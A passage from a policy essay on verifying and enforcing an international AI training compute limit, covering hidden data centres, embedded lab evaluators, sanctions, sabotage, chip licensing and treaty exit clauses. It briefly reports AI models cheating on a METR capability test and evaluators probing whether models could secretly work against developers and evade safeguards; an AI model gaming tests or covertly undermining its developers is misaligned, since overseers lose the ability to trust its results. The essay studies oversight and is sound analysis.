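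The training limit determines whether small sites matter. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings about detection with a rough calculation of how long a hidden site would need to reach each of two possible limits. The calculation assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical peak.

| Hidden site, in H100 equivalents | How easily others find it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
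|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Usually visible unless someone conceals it | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | 10 months | 79 years |

Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, one hidden site with 1,000 chips is not an urgent problem. Under the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, the same site could exceed the limit within a month. A site with 10,000 chips is easier to see but could exceed the lower limit in three days, long before several governments had agreed on what a satellite image showed. A regime with a strict limit therefore has to find the missing chips or the building before training starts.

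A regime that starts with a loose limit will face the same problem later. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, it would have to lower a limit from 10^26 to 10^24 in a little over four years. Better chips would also fit more computing into each hidden site, and better distributed training methods would let small sites combine their work.

Public information is far from enough to rule out hidden sites. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the data centres for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. The largest hidden site could therefore hold roughly a million chips at most, which is far more than a breach would require.

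States may be able to hide less than these figures suggest. Epoch AI concentrated on large sites and used public sources, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. The 10-megawatt boundary is also uncertain, because it comes from a single analysis in which the automated system missed only four sites. But states that deliberately conceal sites might hide more than the figures suggest, since Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

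Their confidence about declared sites also needs qualifying. If monitoring leaves doubts, their last resort is for the operator to shut down the whole site, but a government breaking the agreement could refuse to let anyone cut the power. They do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A laboratory can stay within a compute limit and still break a promise about safety testing or how it uses unreleased models. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any pacing commitment. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such evaluators would shorten the lag by revealing progress before release.

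Only Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators. The White House Accord does not require its outside auditor or evaluator to have a permanent presence or an employee's access. Amodei's November essay lists embedded evaluators as one of five principles for a future law.

Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company equipment, office space and access to internal systems by mid-October. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted.

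Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of a risk report, needs permission to publish. Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, is working with Anthropic on testing models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems a reasonable minimum, because an evaluator that expects more contracts has a reason to be lenient.

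OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but finds that they have much less access than an employee.

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
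| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | One run at first; a broader review of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

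thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. These projects could still find dangerous behaviour that OpenAI has missed. For a pacing agreement, though, the omission matters more than the length of the contracts, because rivals mainly need to know whether the company is keeping its word.

Even with full access, a team of six may be able to investigate an incident but not notice every breach quickly. Jacob Krell, who works for a company that sells security services, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell isn't a neutral observer, but the team is clearly small for the job.

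Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that current Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. Chinese government inspectors might learn just as much as an outside evaluator, and their findings might be easier to enforce, but they report to a government that could want to keep a breach secret.

Beijing likewise has little reason to trust American evaluators such as METR, which works by agreement with an American company. Embedded evaluators can shorten the detection lag between American developers fairly soon. To shorten it between the two countries, each side would need evaluators or evidence that the other trusted, and would have to receive the findings promptly.

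### False alarms and missed breaches

Any detection system will sometimes miss a breach and sometimes accuse a member that has done nothing wrong. Suppose membership is worth V and complying costs C. Cheating saves C and brings an additional gain of G, after the cost of hiding it. A member that the regime finds guilty loses F. The chance of this is d for a cheat and f for an honest member. If staying outside is worth 0, complying is better than staying outside if

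V − C > fF,

and better than cheating if

(d − f)F > C + G.

The second condition shows why false alarms weaken deterrence. A member that may be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. In the following invented example, V is 10, C is 4, G is 5 and F is 20.

| Detection system | Cheats it catches | Honest members it accuses | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Member's best choice |
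|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 60% | 5% | 5 | 3 | Comply |
| Misses more breaches | 40% | 5% | 5 | 7 | Cheat |
| Raises more false alarms | 60% | 20% | 2 | 3 | Cheat |
| Very sensitive | 90% | 35% | −1 | −3 | Stay outside |

The very sensitive system catches nearly every cheat, but it wrongly flags honest members so often that joining isn't worthwhile. A larger penalty does not solve this. If the penalty F doubles to 40 while the system wrongly flags 20 percent of honest members, complying is worth −2 and cheating −9, so a member that would have cheated stays out instead.

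A risk-tolerant member is likely to value the head start from cheating more highly. If G is 8 instead of 5, cheating is worth 6 even under the fairly accurate system, so the member cheats. The regime therefore needs more accurate as well as faster detection to deter this member.

Speed and accuracy can conflict. An extra month of investigation may clear an innocent member, but it gives a guilty one another month of training. A regime could reduce this conflict by inspecting immediately on a weak signal but requiring stronger evidence for a penalty. Members would need to agree in advance on how weak a signal could trigger an inspection, because a member under suspicion would want to delay it.

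### Reading the same signal differently

Members can look at the same evidence, agree on how likely a breach is, and still disagree about what to do. Suppose they all initially think there is a 5 percent chance that a certain state is cheating. A satellite then photographs new cooling equipment of a kind that would appear at 60 percent of hidden training sites and 10 percent of innocent ones. This evidence raises the chance of cheating to 24 percent.

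A cautious member may think that ignoring a real breach would be nine times as bad as making a false accusation. It should then demand an inspection whenever the chance of a breach is above 10 percent. A member that considers the two mistakes equally bad should wait until the chance is above 50 percent. This second member seems complacent about catastrophe to the first, and may suspect the first of looking for an excuse to spy.

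Risk-tolerant members will not always react more slowly. A member that worries little about catastrophe but a lot about losing the race may respond to a 24 percent chance of a breach by secretly preparing to race. That preparation could produce the next suspicious signal. A cautious member might eventually do the same because, as in the models discussed earlier, it loses much of its reason for restraint once it believes its rival is going ahead anyway.

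Tests of AI models can be just as ambiguous. When METR (2026) measured how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. If a capability trigger used such a measurement, two members could disagree about whether the model had crossed it without either misreporting the data. Members could prevent this particular dispute by agreeing before the test on how to count cheating, but developers keep producing models that behave in ways no test designer expected.

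### What secrecy costs

Such disputes are harder to settle when some members cannot see the evidence. METR did that evaluation under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which helps readers judge the result, but they cannot check what the company might have removed.

Evaluators often need the information that a company most wants to protect. Reuters reports that this has led to disputes and redactions, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a narrower restriction. According to thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A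 rival would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was a harmless trade secret or evidence of a breach.

In the earlier example, if keeping code secret lowers the chance of catching a cheat from 60 to 40 percent, the member switches from complying to cheating. But openness can also change the member's choice. If inspections would expose secrets worth 6, complying would lose it 10 instead of 4, and it would do better to stay outside the regime. China's reported refusal to let outsiders see model weights may reflect a similar judgement.

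Methods that reveal only whether a member has complied could relieve some of this pressure. Limits on the connections between chips require no access to code, and secure hardware could run tests that both sides had approved without showing either side the other's data. These methods would most help the leading state, which has the most secrets to lose. But they are mostly unfinished, so for the next few years members would have to choose between showing inspectors more and trusting one another for longer.

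## Punishing a breach when punishment is costly

Once members find a breach, they need a response that the violator would have wanted to avoid. In most of the models above, that response is to start racing too. Any member with a frontier developer can make that threat without a court or a treaty body. But carrying it out exposes the punisher to the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

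### Who fears a race, and who would start one

Fudenberg and Koh show that, unless the hazard is too high, a permanent race gives each firm the lowest payoff it could get in any equilibrium of their model, so no credible threat in the model is harsher. How much the threat of a race deters a firm depends on how dangerous the firm thinks a race would be. The table uses the same values as before, with safety measures advancing at half the speed of a racing firm.

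| Member's estimate of the hazard | What a permanent race would cost it | What it would do if it led a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4% of its payoff from pacing | Race |
| 0.9 | 14% | Race |
| 1.2 | 22% | Slow down, at least for a while |

Extending the model to members with different hazards is again an inference, but it suggests two weaknesses in the threat of a race. The threat deters the most risk-tolerant member least, because that member loses least from a race. Others may also doubt that the most cautious member would carry out the threat. If the cautious member is ahead, it does better to slow down even while its rival races, so a risk-tolerant member that is behind could break the limit and catch up without provoking it.

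In the model, the cautious member's threat to race becomes believable again once the laggard overtakes it, because the danger depends only on the most advanced AI and a follower that races adds nothing to that danger. In reality, a laboratory in second place could also have an accident. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is level with its rival cannot believably threaten to race if it thinks a catastrophe would be about nine times as bad as winning would be good, because it would rather pause alone.

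Some parties would not see a race as a punishment. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who always choose safe development expect 59 points each. If both always choose unsafe development, each expects 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. A player who puts the chance of disaster below about 13 percent would therefore prefer the race.

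### The temptation to forgive

A threat to race can also fail because nobody wants to carry it out after a breach. In the yearly prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two racing parties get 1 each but would get 3 each if they went back to pacing, so both have a reason to forgive the breach. A party that expects forgiveness gains 1 from each breach and loses nothing later.

One solution is a punishment that benefits the injured party. Suppose the cheat has to hold back for a year while the other party races, after which both pace again. The cheat gets 0 that year and the injured party gets 4, so the injured party has no reason to cut the punishment short. In this game, the one-year punishment deters a breach as well as a permanent race does, because both work if a party values a payoff next year at more than a third of the same payoff this year.

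For AI, the equivalent is for the cheat to stop training until the others catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy works roughly this way when firms start unequal, in that the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up. The follower's racing is harmless in the model because the follower stays behind the frontier. With the values above, the follower would close the gap in half the time the cheat took to open it.

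Penance works only if a member that cheated prefers it to racing on. After a long breach it won't, because it would have to wait too long for safety measures to catch up. By the model's formulas, a member that estimates the hazard at 0.9 would never agree to stop after racing for more than about 0.12 units of time, and for a member that estimates it at 0.6, the limit is about 0.04. Penance therefore suits small breaches that inspectors find early, and it suits risk-tolerant members least.

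If a punitive race begins, it may be hard to end. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each decide when to stop racing for good. When each firm can see the other's progress clearly, the race stops in every equilibrium, but each firm would like to stop second and waits for proof that its rival has stopped. When monitoring is very noisy, the firms may never stop. When the firms have little trust that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A discovered breach would probably reduce the members' trust in each other.

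### Penalties that do not require a race

The other available penalties differ in who can use them and what they cost. The comparison below is rough.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Speed | Cost to the punisher | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | A government, on companies within its reach | Months or years | Low | Low at home; trade disputes abroad |
| Exclusion from a market | A government with a large market | Weeks or months | Its own users lose the product | Moderate |
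| Denial of chips | The United States and allied chip-making countries | Slow, because installed chips keep working | Lost sales, and more reason for the target to make its own | Moderate |
| Loss of rented computing | Mainly the United States | Weeks or months | Lost revenue for data centres | Moderate |
| Trade sanctions | Any large economy | Months or years | Higher prices and retaliation | Moderate to high |
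| Sabotage | States with strong cyber or military forces | Days to months | Retaliation | High, up to war |
| Limits built into chips | Whoever issues the licences | Potentially days | The devices, and limits on its own chips | Low, unless a member tampers with them |

A government can fine its own developers without endangering anyone, so a threat to fine them is more believable than a threat to race. But the fine has to be large enough to deter them. California's frontier AI law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion, but it might still pay that for a lead it expected to keep, and a regulator can do more by barring the model from sale.

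Market exclusion also gives Europe some influence over American developers that sell there. But the American government may treat the penalty as an attack on its industry. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Fines and exclusion would do little against a secret government project, which has no customers to lose, and a government that ordered the breach will not punish the laboratory that carried it out.

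Trade sanctions can reach the government itself. They would also let China punish the United States, which it cannot do by withholding advanced chips. But the dispute over rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, suggests that such sanctions might not last. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exporting these metals, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Within weeks, the two countries agreed to suspend several measures for a year, including an American rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Since both soon preferred a deal even though each could hurt the other, a government considering a breach might expect the same leniency.

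The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made leniency harder by making the return of sanctions the default. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which showed that even an automatic penalty depends on other states to apply it.

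### Chips and rented computing

Refusing to sell chips punishes a breach slowly, because the target keeps the chips it already has. A ban on new sales would not stop a hidden site that could break a strict limit within days, though it would make later breaches harder.

Renting is different because the computing power stays in someone else's building. Of the eight sets of enforcement measures that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's draft treaty would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. The United States has since restricted such access on its own. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries, and it took effect three days later.

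Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. At the rate assumed earlier, they would take over ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP but less than six weeks to reach 10^24. The rule could therefore obstruct a large breach of a loose limit, but not a breach of the strict limit in MIRI's draft.

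Restricting rented computing can also affect chips that are already abroad, which an ordinary export ban does not. A data centre needs a licence if it starts using those chips to serve a restricted company above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence, and a developer could finish a large training run in that time. To use rented computing as a penalty, a regime would need contracts that let data centres cut off a customer within days.

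The punisher also depends on many other parties. Data centres have to check who ultimately owns their customers, and foreign governments have to tolerate the checks. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that allow evasion. Such restrictions could make the rule more effective, but they would extend a dispute with China to countries that had broken no agreement.

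### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can already stop a rival from dominating them through AI, and would do so by sabotaging its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Rivals would start with spying, then covertly corrupt training runs or damage chips. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

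Hendrycks and colleagues expect voluntary pauses to achieve little, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. They also think sabotage would be hard to prevent. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies or hackers could still get in.

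Unlike the threat to race, this threat takes away the cheat's gain, so it can deter a government that has no fear of a catastrophe. In the earlier models, the most risk-tolerant member determined whether an agreement could survive. Under MAIM, a project is at risk if any capable rival considers it too dangerous, which gives the most cautious state much more influence. But that state has to be willing to risk retaliation, and the others may see its caution as an excuse to hold them back.

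*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites three attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These are imperfect comparisons. Germany was already at war with the Allies, and neither Iran nor North Korea could threaten the United States as China can. North Korea also built nuclear weapons despite the sabotage. China in the early 1960s is a closer comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme at that time. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

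Covert sabotage may also fail to discourage further cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which helps an attacker stay hidden. But a developer that blames a failed run on bad luck learns nothing about the penalty for cheating, so the attack may only delay that run. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to publicize their readiness to attack and clarify the steps of escalation, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. That publicity might also lead a cheating developer to suspect sabotage when a run fails.

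Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise three main objections:

- Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers do without large data centres, so sabotage can only delay them.
- If cyber defences improve, missiles may be the only way left to stop a project, and a government could fire them at the wrong building. Even countries at war have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks.
- States have to know that their rivals consider a project intolerable. One that hasn't understood this may continue without meaning to provoke anyone.

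Differences in risk tolerance make the last objection stronger. A government that thinks a training run is nearly harmless will find it hard to believe that another would risk war over it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to help states tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. Inspections would reduce mistakes about what a data centre is doing, but not disagreements about how dangerous that activity is.

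Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race might also lead to war and a delay could give safety research more time. Sabotage seems most defensible as a last resort under an agreement that uses inspectors and lesser penalties first.

### Limits built into the chips

Hardware could enforce a limit without anyone ordering an attack or a sanction. With *offline licensing*, for example, a chip works only while it has a valid licence. If licences lasted a week and members renewed them only for sites that had passed inspection, a member that cheated could lose its computing power within days. The other members could let its licences expire without first agreeing to punish it.

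Koopmanschap and Barten find offline licensing in three of the eight sets of measures and "kill-switches" in four. They do not examine who would decide to use them, because they leave penalties out of their analysis. That decision could be the hardest part, because if Washington could switch off China's chips, Beijing would have to trust it never to do so in an unrelated crisis.

Aarne and Petrie discuss designs for countries that do not trust each other. In one, each device contains two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly give its own processor an advantage. They suggest that this might raise the added cost from about 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. The two processors would still need a shared protective casing, which could mean placing one bloc's casing inside the other's.

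None of this is ready for a treaty. Aarne and Petrie think an international body could quickly adopt an interim standard based on existing security modules, but companies designed those modules mostly to resist commercial threats, and a determined state might defeat them. The physical casing is the least mature part because nobody can check it as rigorously as software. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave an optimistic estimate of two years. That time is almost up, and no government has announced a device that both the United States and China trust.

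Even a good design needs inspectors at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining perhaps one finished device in a thousand very closely. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The 37 percent chance of missing them all matters if the limit is low enough for 1,000 chips to break it quickly. Other checks would make tampering harder, but Aarne and Petrie still assume that members would retaliate against anyone they caught. Hardware therefore lets members use political penalties less often, but they still need them.

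### Punishing only those who pledged

Members also have to decide whether to punish everyone who takes risks or only those who promised not to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches in a simulated race.

The simulation has 100 developers, who compete in pairs for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Safe development costs 1 per round, while unsafe development costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. A developer that takes risks may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing better.

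The chance of disaster creates three zones. Below 33 percent, developers do best as a group if everyone takes risks. Above 78 percent, safety spreads without any help. Between these limits they face a dilemma. If the chance is 60 percent, the payoffs per round are about:

| This developer's choice | The other is safe | The other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Both developers would prefer mutual safety, but each does better by taking risks. A sanction slows its target, and a competitor that imposes one is slowed too. Han and colleagues first apply sanctions to all unsafe development. When a sanction slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it suppresses risk-taking even in the lowest-risk zone, where they consider risk-taking beneficial. When it slows both equally, much unsafe development remains in the middle zone.

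In the next version of the model, developers can promise each other to be safe. Only those who break the promise are sanctioned, and anyone may refuse to promise and take risks openly. This does better overall. Developers who take risks openly dominate when the danger is low, and there is less unsafe development in the middle zone. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. If punishment is inefficient, some developers still promise safety and then cheat.

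The study offers a good reason to keep sanctions for broken promises, but some of its assumptions fit a training regime badly. It assumes that breaches are visible, so developers never punish the wrong party, and that all developers face the same risk. Real governments would disagree about which zone they were in, and one that put the chance of disaster at 25 percent would see no reason to pledge.

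Most importantly, a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it. The supposed benefit of risk-taking below 33 percent disappears if a disaster could kill people everywhere. A training regime also cannot ignore the United States or China if either openly takes risks. In the main version of the model, developers that have promised safety take risks themselves when their competitor refuses to promise. This helps keep refusal from being profitable, but among great powers it would mean going back to the race. Limiting sanctions to members would be fairer to those who stayed out, but the regime would then have to give them another reason to join.

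### When export controls could be a penalty

American chip controls currently do not distinguish between those who keep a promise and those who break one. The new rental rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, so no Chinese developer can escape it by training more slowly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to stop certain foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US national security and foreign policy interests.

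Washington has changed the controls for other reasons too. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China and began deciding case by case, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports. Trump had already decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for a share of the revenue, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* puts at 25 percent. The United States gave up some of its leverage in return for money rather than restraint by China. It tightened the controls again in November, and the new rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

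A penalty works only if the target is better off complying. Suppose full access to American chips is worth 10 to China and access under the current controls is worth 4. Controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to keep a training limit. If the United States gave China access worth 7 while it complied and cut that back to 4 after a breach, China would lose 3 by breaching, but the United States would have to accept a stronger rival while China complied.

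Rivalry makes the threat to restore the controls more believable, because a government that wants to hold China back will be glad to restore them and is less likely to forgive a breach too easily. But the same motive gives it a reason to allege breaches that did not happen, and to keep the controls after China has returned to compliance. China would therefore believe the threat to restore the controls more readily than the promise to lift them.

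That fear has some basis. A 1974 US law denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, including the Soviet Union. By 1994 the US government had found that Russia fully complied, but Congress did not lift the restriction until 2012.

Export controls could still do both jobs if the two governments kept those jobs separate. The United States might keep its ban on the most advanced chips for as long as the rivalry lasts, while making access to a defined quantity of other chips, or of rented computing, depend on compliance with the training limit. A body that both sides trusted would have to decide whether a breach had occurred, and access would return automatically after an agreed period of compliance. BIS already reviews applications under the November rule case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so it could approve more rented computing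 without a new ban or a new law. The Treasury helped write the rule, and its secretary, Bessent, leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, which would make such an offer easier to coordinate. But the offer would be worth less to Beijing as China's own chips improved.

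## Leaving, loosening and renewing the agreement

If the agreement has an exit clause, a government that no longer wants to keep a training limit can leave instead of cheating. It can announce its withdrawal, wait out a notice period and then train as it likes. The other members would have no breach to punish, although they might start racing too.

### Why states agree to exits

Exit clauses lead more states to join a treaty, and those states may accept stricter terms. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) compares the clauses to insurance, because they let a state end its obligations easily if the agreement turns out badly. A state that can leave openly also has less reason to stay in and cheat. But governments may use the clause, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members that expect this put less effort into complying, and in a training regime they would also prepare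 to race each other in AI development.

Governments do leave treaties, though not often. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of those agreements. Even a lawful withdrawal has drawbacks for the state that leaves. Averell Schmidt finds that the treaty's other members go on to ratify fewer agreements with it.

Omitting a withdrawal clause does not fully prevent members from leaving. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member of a treaty without such a clause may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give twelve months' notice. A government determined to race ahead in AI could still leave without meeting these conditions, but it would be in breach of the treaty.

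The notice period limits surprise. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that long notice makes sudden opportunism less likely and so encourages states to join. In the earlier example with three risk estimates, the member that put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent would defect if that gave it more than a 55 percent chance of winning the race. If it has to give notice, its rivals can prepare to start on the same day, so its chance of winning against equals is only about 50 percent. Even this member would then stay, but a member with a lead that expected to win 60 percent of the time would still leave.

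### Temporary escapes

A state may want a temporary exception rather than a permanent exit. Most trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a government suspend a concession, for instance to protect an industry from a sudden rise in imports. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting, provided that using them carries a moderate penalty. Governments use the clause all the time if the penalty is too light, but abandon the agreement under severe pressure if it is too heavy. A government that accepts the penalty shows that it intends to comply again later.

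Suppose that training above the cap is worth 1 to a member in a normal year and 6 in an emergency, such as a pandemic in which a stronger model might help design vaccines. The member would lose 5 if the agreement collapsed. At any price between 1 and 5, it would use the clause only in emergencies. A more risk-tolerant member might value the same run at 3 in a normal year and lose only 4 from a collapse, so the price would have to be between 3 and 4. If it valued a normal year's run more than the agreement, no price would work.

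Rosendorff and Milner study two identical countries, so applying different values to each member goes beyond their model. Trade measures are also easier to reverse than AI training. A government can remove a tariff when an emergency ends, but it cannot undo a catastrophe or make its developers forget what they learned from an extra training run. An escape clause for AI would be safer if it covered only duties that a member could resume without lasting harm, such as a deadline for installing monitoring equipment.

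### Agreements with an end date

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a fixed-term promise can be more credible than a permanent one when conditions are likely to change. Her example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave exporting countries quotas to stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers were growing fast and wanted flexibility. The two sides could agree because the deal was temporary. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

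Members of a training regime would have similar disagreements about their changing ranking. Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a state that expects to become more powerful makes a concession by accepting terms that are hard to leave. If China expects to close the gap with the United States, it has reason to want a short term or an easy exit. A short term also lowers the stakes of the first negotiation. Fearon (1998) shows in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the longer states expect a deal to last, the easier it is to enforce but the harder they may bargain over its terms.

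In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005), a random sample of agreements supports the prediction that states choose fixed durations more often when the future is uncertain and when they are more averse to risk. The risk in that study is that an agreement will benefit a state less than expected. A government could strongly dislike that risk and still accept a fairly high risk of catastrophe from AI.

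A known end date gives the parties a reason to cheat before it arrives. In the yearly prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a party that breaks the agreement gains 1 at once and loses 2 in each later year. If racing is certain to follow year five, neither party has anything to lose by cheating in that year. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in year four either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

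A realistic chance of renewal prevents this. Suppose a party values each year at nine-tenths of the year before. It will comply in the final year if it sees more than about a 6 percent chance of permanent renewal. If renewal would bring at most two more years of mutual restraint, it needs to see a chance of about 29 percent.

### Conditions for loosening a limit

Most proposals to limit AI training expect the limits to end someday, but few explain how. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes up this question for a compute limit that the NATO countries and China have signed. A relaxation condition is one that, once met, loosens the limit. Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria, listed here in order of importance:

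- *Accuracy*: whether meeting the condition means that the risks are under control, even when companies are trying to satisfy it by any means available.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: whether a state can still leave if it changes its mind about the risks and benefits.
- *Verifiability*: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- *Precedent*: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

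Finke then rates seven types of condition:

| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
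| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one author's rough judgements, and some are debatable. A lack of incidents gets a medium score for accuracy, although Finke doubts that safety under the limit reveals much about safety without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also deliberately cause incidents. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, so a condition of no incidents might never be met. A joint project would end the race between companies, but it would still have to decide when to go ahead, and some governments might fear the project itself.

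Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, scores best on accuracy, but nobody knows how to specify it. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that required developers to pass such a test could therefore be strict or lax depending on who took part and for how long. A risk-tolerant member would presumably accept the easier version.

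Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

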